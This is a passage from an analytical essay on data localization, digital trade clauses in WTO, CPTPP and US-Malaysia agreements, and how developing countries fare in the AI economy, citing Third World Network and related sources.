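The human-rights objection is harder for TWN to answer, because it is about what governments do with the freedom they keep. Masinsin and Jahangir (2025) argue in *Data localization* that local storage makes it easier for officials to obtain personal data and put pressure on companies. They cite a 2023 Pakistani bill that would require companies to store all personal data in the country. Activists there fear that the government could then get records that technology companies now refuse to hand over. They also write that Vietnam's government has used localization provisions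 to make social media platforms remove "illegal" speech, which often includes criticism of those in power.

Unlike the Pakistani case, which is a prediction about a bill, the Vietnamese case describes what a government has done. It also suggests that trade clauses offer weak protection, since Vietnam belongs to the CPTPP. An anti-localization clause covers where servers are and does not require police to get a judge's permission before reading the data on them. Data stored abroad is also at risk, because foreign authorities may demand it.

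Raghavan does not discuss surveillance by a country's own government. A TWN author could reply that a state should have independent courts and a working privacy law before it requires local storage. Hill's view that personal data belongs to private life would support that condition. But the condition would also rule out localization, at least for now, in many of the countries whose policy space TWN wants to protect.

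### The rules lose their main sponsor

In October 2023, the United States dropped its demand for free data flows at the WTO because, according to Medine, it wanted more room to regulate technology companies. The United States was also restricting data flows of its own. Rangel and colleagues list a 2024 law against selling Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries and a rule, in force since 2015, requiring cloud contractors to keep defense data on US territory. In 2023, California ordered companies to keep certain reproductive health records inside the state. Civil society groups disagreed about the reversal at the WTO. Rangel and colleagues defend governments' room to regulate data, while Freedom House, the democracy organization where Masinsin works, warned that the reversal made localization look legitimate.

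The E-Commerce Agreement of July 2024 has no clause on data flows or source code. An earlier draft that Kanth summarizes had 38 articles, on subjects such as electronic signatures, spam and open government data. It included an article on protecting personal data as well as an exception for it, whereas Raghavan had complained that privacy was treated only as an exception. Its articles on review and withdrawal partly address the worry that the rules would be permanent.

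The United States did not take part, even after the data clauses were removed. Kanth attributes its absence to disagreements over security exceptions, procedures and the exception for personal data, among other things. The number of participants fell from 91 to the 66 that adopted the interim arrangements in March 2026. Those 66 represent about 70 percent of world trade, according to the conference chair's summary, which Kanth reported in April. Kanth objects that WTO rules do not provide for an "interim arrangement" when members lack consensus.

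TWN's sources disagree about which agreements this objection covers. Raghavan wrote in 2019 that an agreement among some members outside the WTO framework would be illegal. Kelsey, whom Kanth quotes at length, thinks such an agreement would be "relatively uncontroversial", as the trans-Pacific one was, but she objects to the 66 governments presenting theirs as a WTO instrument. Her objection is easier to defend, but it gives a country no reason to fear the agreement's contents.

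Goh (2026) reports in a TWN update, *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, that at the same conference Brazil opposed a five-year extension of the ban on customs duties on electronic transmissions. Brazil argued, among other things, that a longer ban would limit developing countries' policy space and digital sovereignty.

### The agreement between Malaysia and the United States

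The data clauses disappeared from the WTO text, but the United States put a new one into its October 2025 agreement with Malaysia. Article 3.2 commits Malaysia to ensuring data transfers "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections, for the conduct of business" (World Trade Institute, *Malaysia*), while the United States makes no matching commitment. Rangel and colleagues found the same imbalance in the US agreement with Cambodia.

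The article does not explain which borders are trusted or which protections are appropriate. A footnote confirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, but it is attached to a separate duty not to discriminate against US digital services. That duty is also vague. *Comparing the Digital Trade Provisions in the New U.S. Trade Deals* (2026) asks whether a similar ban, on discriminatory digital taxes, defines discrimination by a measure's effect or its intent. The main text has no clause against data localization, so Malaysia could probably require hospitals to keep a local copy of their scans, provided the rule treated US companies equally.

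If Malaysia banned the scans from leaving the country, no panel would hear the dispute, because its agreement with the United States, unlike the CPTPP, doesn't provide for one. A government that believes the other has broken a provision may act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable". The United States could therefore decide for itself that the ban was a breach and raise tariffs. Malaysia must also consult Washington before it signs a digital trade agreement with another country if that agreement "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". A commentary published by Just International, which is separate from TWN, warns that the digital articles could slow Malaysia's policymaking in a fast-changing field.

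Leaving the agreement would be legally simple, since either side may end it with 180 days' notice. It has not yet entered into force, which requires both governments to notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures. After the US Supreme Court struck down the underlying tariffs, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, called the agreement "null and void" on 15 March 2026. His government retracted this the next day and reaffirmed it the day after that, according to CSIS's *The Latest on Southeast Asia*. By July, he was promising to consult members of parliament before any decision on ratification, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

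Malaysia still uses the agreement in negotiations. Johari told parliament on 1 December that new US tariffs could bring the total on Malaysian goods to 28 percent, and he cited the agreement's promise of no more than 19 percent, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). The talks will run until the first quarter of 2027. If Malaysia ratified the agreement to secure the 19 percent ceiling, it would also commit to letting data leave the country.

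## Data and who gains from AI

Much of the data that free-flow clauses cover can also be used to train artificial intelligence (AI). In the introduction to Third World Resurgence's 2024 *AI* cover story, the editors write that AI requires data, computing power and engineering talent, and that a handful of US companies hold most of all three, with Chinese companies not far behind. They want the public to have a say in what AI is for and favor "open data accessible to all".

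The introduction to Third World Resurgence's *AI* (2024) is the part of the issue closest to TWN's own view. The issue carries a notice that the views in it are not necessarily TWN's. Two of the six articles that follow the introduction deal directly with who gains from AI. One is by Cédric Leterme, a researcher at Gresea, a small research center in Brussels, and first appeared in a French-language magazine. The other is by Cecilia Rikap, an economist at University College London, and first appeared on the website Bot Populi in July 2023.

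### From minerals to chatbots

*AI will not save the South*, by Leterme, begins with a World Bank report's hypothetical example of an agriculture minister using AI to find out what is damaging leaves on farms. He thinks such examples distract from how companies produce AI. More complex systems need more computing power, data and engineers, and the big US and Chinese technology companies use their hold on these to extend their lead.

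In his account, developing countries tend to occupy the worst positions in the production chain. Chile supplies lithium and the Democratic Republic of Congo supplies cobalt. Chinese workers assemble the hardware, and African and Southeast Asian countries take in much of the electronic waste. "Click workers" label training data for very low pay. Companies also get people's data for little or nothing and use it to build services that they sell back at a high price.

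Leterme writes that OpenAI paid Kenyan workers $2 an hour to teach ChatGPT not to make racist or sexist comments. According to South Asia Monitor's *Global South Must Reclaim Data Sovereignty*, which cites a Time investigation, outsourcing firms such as Sama employed the workers, and some earned as little as $1.32 an hour. A data localization law would not raise their pay, which depends on labor law and on how easily Sama's clients can move the work elsewhere, nor would it raise the price of cobalt. Data is the only contribution on Leterme's list that the data clauses in trade agreements directly affect.

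eTrade for all, an UNCTAD-led partnership, takes a more hopeful view of a similar list. Drawing on the WTO's World Trade Report 2025, it presents minerals, data hosting, the local adaptation of AI models and even training data as openings for less advanced economies, provided that they get fair compensation and protect workers. The disagreement is about value capture, meaning who ends up with the income from a product, as distinct from who contributed to making it.

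Leterme sees few ways for governments to improve their share. He quotes Anita Gurumurthy of IT for Change, the Indian group where Singh also works, who warns that countries wanting local data infrastructure often enter "AI partnerships" that give foreign companies easy access to citizens' data. He argues that free-flow clauses and clauses protecting software source code would narrow governments' options further. He welcomes the 2023 US reversal but suspects that the government also wanted freedom to cut technological ties with China. He proposes "digital non-alignment", with global rules decided at the United Nations.

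### How concentrated AI is

Leterme cites a 2021 UNCTAD finding that the United States and China accounted for 94 percent of all AI start-up funding between 2016 and 2020, before ChatGPT appeared. UNCTAD's *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* (2025) has later figures for other measures. In 2022, 100 companies carried out 40 percent of the world's business-funded research and development. US companies accounted for about half of that group's spending and Chinese companies for 13 percent, up from 2 percent ten years earlier. No other developing country had a company in the group. The United States also had about a third of the top 500 supercomputers and more than half of their combined performance.

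The research figures cover every industry, and none of the newer numbers updates the start-up measure, so the newer numbers cannot show whether AI has become more concentrated since 2020. The supercomputer ranking probably understates the American lead because it leaves out many of the private data centers where companies train AI. UNCTAD's *Commission on Science and Technology for Development, 29th session*, the opening statement to a 2026 UN meeting, says that countries still fighting hunger, malaria and tuberculosis cannot afford to train advanced systems.

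Gurumurthy and her colleague Nandini Chami go further in a 2026 issue of Third World Resurgence, concluding that "it is not possible for the majority world to play catch-up". They write that Africa has less than 1 percent of the world's data center capacity, and that in some countries one graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train and run AI, costs 60 to 75 percent of GDP per person.

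Where GDP per person is $2,000, that comes to $1,200 to $1,500, roughly the price of a good graphics card for a home computer. Data center chips cost many times more, and a large model needs thousands of them, so this figure understates the gap for anyone hoping to train one and overstates it for a university with a small project. China's rise also shows that a developing country can catch up, although China had over a billion people and kept out most large American platforms, which few governments could copy.

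### Who learns from whom

Rikap examines who gains knowledge as well as income from AI. She mapped the organizations that presented most often at 14 leading AI conferences and found Google and Microsoft at the center. Microsoft also linked Western organizations with Chinese ones, which otherwise seldom wrote papers together. She concludes that many institutions help create AI, but a few companies take a disproportionate share of the profits.

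A map of conferences shows who takes part in research but not what anyone earns from it. Rikap's account of Microsoft and OpenAI is better evidence on earnings. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 and received an exclusive license to GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It later committed another $10 billion, and by early 2023 it owned 49 percent of OpenAI, according to people Rikap interviewed. OpenAI could gather text from the web by itself, but it gave up a large share of its future income for money and computing power, which suggests that these were scarcer than text.

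Rikap also argues that users improve ChatGPT, because every question produces data for retraining it. UNCTAD had earlier described a cycle of users and data for platforms. The full text of its 2025 report extends this cycle to AI models and warns that the cycle makes it harder for latecomers to enter the market (UNCTAD, 2025).

But Rikap is wrong to say that such models improve by themselves the more people use them. A language model doesn't learn from a conversation as it happens. The developer has to save the conversation and train the model on it later, and a customer can forbid this in a contract. A health ministry could do so in its purchase terms, without needing a law on where the servers are.

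### What data can buy

A country with little computing power and few engineers gains more from controlling some kinds of data than others. Text on the public web gives it almost no bargaining power. AI companies have already copied the text, and a local storage rule would not bring the copies back. Companies abroad can also read new pages as long as the sites stay open. A country might seek payment under copyright law, but the free-flow and anti-localization clauses don't deal with copyright.

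Companies cannot simply copy websites to collect health records, land registers or recordings of languages that few people write online. States already restrict some data of this kind. Rangel and colleagues cite Australia, which limits where sensitive electronic health records may go; India, which requires insurance data to stay in domestic data centers; and South Korea, which restricts exports of certain map data.

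For specialized programs, such data may be the scarcest input. A program that recognizes crop diseases in photographs needs far less computing power than a general chatbot, but it needs pictures of the diseases on local farms. UNCTAD's case studies of AI in developing countries include two tools for pest and disease control, Tumaini and MkulimaGPT. In the World Bank example that Leterme criticizes, a poor country therefore has a good deal to offer.

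For larger systems, a country could trade access to its data for what it lacks. A health ministry with a million scans might let a foreign company train on them in return for computing time, jobs for local engineers and a copy of the finished program. Gurumurthy in effect complains that governments already make such trades through AI partnerships and get too little in return. If so, companies want the data, and ministries need people who can judge its value before they negotiate.

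The ministry would still be in a weak position later, because a company that rents out computing power can raise the price or end the contract next year, while the ministry can't easily take back what a program has learned from its scans. It would do better to keep the scans on its own machines and let the company work on them there, under terms that also cover what happens to the trained program.

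Trade clauses limit a government's bargaining power over data less than Leterme suggests. Even in a CPTPP country, a ministry can probably withhold public hospitals' scans or charge for them. The clauses matter more for privately held data, such as phone companies' records, because they stop the government from threatening to ban transfers abroad.

The United States has used tariff threats to get similar concessions. In 2025, according to Gurumurthy and Chami, it threatened India with 50 percent tariffs and pressed it to give up digital services taxes, regulation of cross-border data flows and localization measures. This is some evidence that control over data is worth having, although the digital services taxes may explain part of the pressure.

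TWN's more recent coverage of AI gives computing power more attention. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports on the *Joint statement* (2026) that two networks of developing-country groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued before a UN meeting on AI in July. They propose "a global facility for public compute", a network of research centers that researchers from developing countries could use. This would give those researchers computing power that their countries badly lack, but Lean does not report who would pay for it.

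The two networks also say that governance of cross-border data flows must respect "development sovereignty" and that communities should have the right to steer how others reuse their data. These positions are hard to reconcile with the open data that the magazine's editors wanted in 2024, because OpenAI could use such data as freely as a university in Nairobi could.

### When the model is free

By late 2026, the price of a single AI task had fallen steeply, so Leterme's claim that companies sell AI services back at a high price no longer held for individual tasks. Some developers, many of them Chinese, also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with suitable machines can download and run these models, and the best of them are only months behind the leading American ones.

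Rikap doubted in 2023 that free models would help much. The one she described had about 176 billion parameters, while she put the leading private models at over a trillion. She added that users would need computing power and scarce engineers to adapt a free model, and might pay more than they would to rent a finished service from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Her size comparison is out of date, but users still need the computing power and engineers. The civil society groups that Lean quotes say that even open-source models often depend on proprietary systems for hosting and distribution.

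A country's total spending on AI can rise even as each task gets cheaper. If the price of a task falls by 90% and the country uses AI twenty times as much, it pays twice as much in total. Its people get far more for their money, but if they rent the service from abroad, more income leaves the country.

Lean cites an analysis by RAND, an American think tank, that found US models received about 93 percent of visits to the major chatbot sites in August 2025 and Chinese models around 6 percent. Visits are a poor measure of how many people use downloadable models, because someone who runs one on a private server doesn't have to visit the developer's site.

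Running a model locally can also protect data better than a localization law. If a ministry runs the model on its own servers, it can keep its questions and records from the developer, who then can't train on them. But the ministry has no say in how well the next version will handle local languages, or whether it will be free. Gavi's *The Global South Needs to Own Its AI Revolution* therefore urges developing countries to build their own models as well, such as Lelapa AI's Vulavula. It cites the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of relying on efficiency instead of large-scale computing.

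### Inspecting foreign systems

Suppose a health ministry suspects that an imported program misses tumors in local patients. Neither data clauses nor source-code clauses prevent the ministry from testing the program on local scans. If the program fails, the ministry may ask to see the training data or the source code (the instructions that programmers wrote) to find out why.

Article 14.17 of the CPTPP bars governments from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing, selling or using software. It covers only mass-market software, which might not include a specialized hospital program, and exempts software for critical infrastructure. Article 19.16 of the USMCA also protects algorithms expressed in the code, but it lets a regulator or court demand access for a specific investigation. Under the USMCA, a ministry could therefore examine the code after a complaint but could not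 require every foreign supplier to hand it over before selling the software.

This makes routine audits harder, though code alone explains little about an AI model's behavior, which depends largely on its weights and training data. It is unclear whether weights count as source code. The pressure comes from the EU and UK as well as Washington. According to Bot Populi, their recent trade agreements with India also contain terms against source-code disclosure and in favor of unrestricted data flows.

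Rangel and colleagues argue that data clauses could also limit AI regulation. The US Federal Trade Commission can order a company to delete improperly obtained data and any model trained on it, as it did in 2021 with a photo storage business that had built facial recognition models from customers' data. Rangel and colleagues fear that a company could fight such an order under the USMCA's free-flow clause by applying the WTO Appellate Body's reading of "restriction" as anything with a limiting effect.

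Rangel and colleagues also cite Clearview, an American facial recognition company. Privacy authorities in France, the Netherlands, Italy and Greece have fined it, and regulators have ordered it to delete people's data. Clearview has refused to comply, saying it has no office or customers in the EU. Rangel and colleagues think that if the United States and the EU had a free-flow clause, Clearview would very likely call such orders illegal trade barriers. But Clearview would need the US government to bring the case, and the orders apply whether or not the data crosses a border. The EU could also argue that punishing unlawful collection is a legitimate policy objective.

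Rangel and colleagues see a similar risk for laws that make companies share data, such as the EU's Data Act, which the US Chamber of Commerce has attacked as a restriction on data flows. Under a clause like the USMCA's, a company could argue that a duty to share is so costly that it limits transfers. The same argument could be used even against a law requiring hospitals to share scans with approved developers. The argument is weak, because such a law would still let companies send the scans abroad, but a government that cannot afford a long dispute might drop the law anyway.
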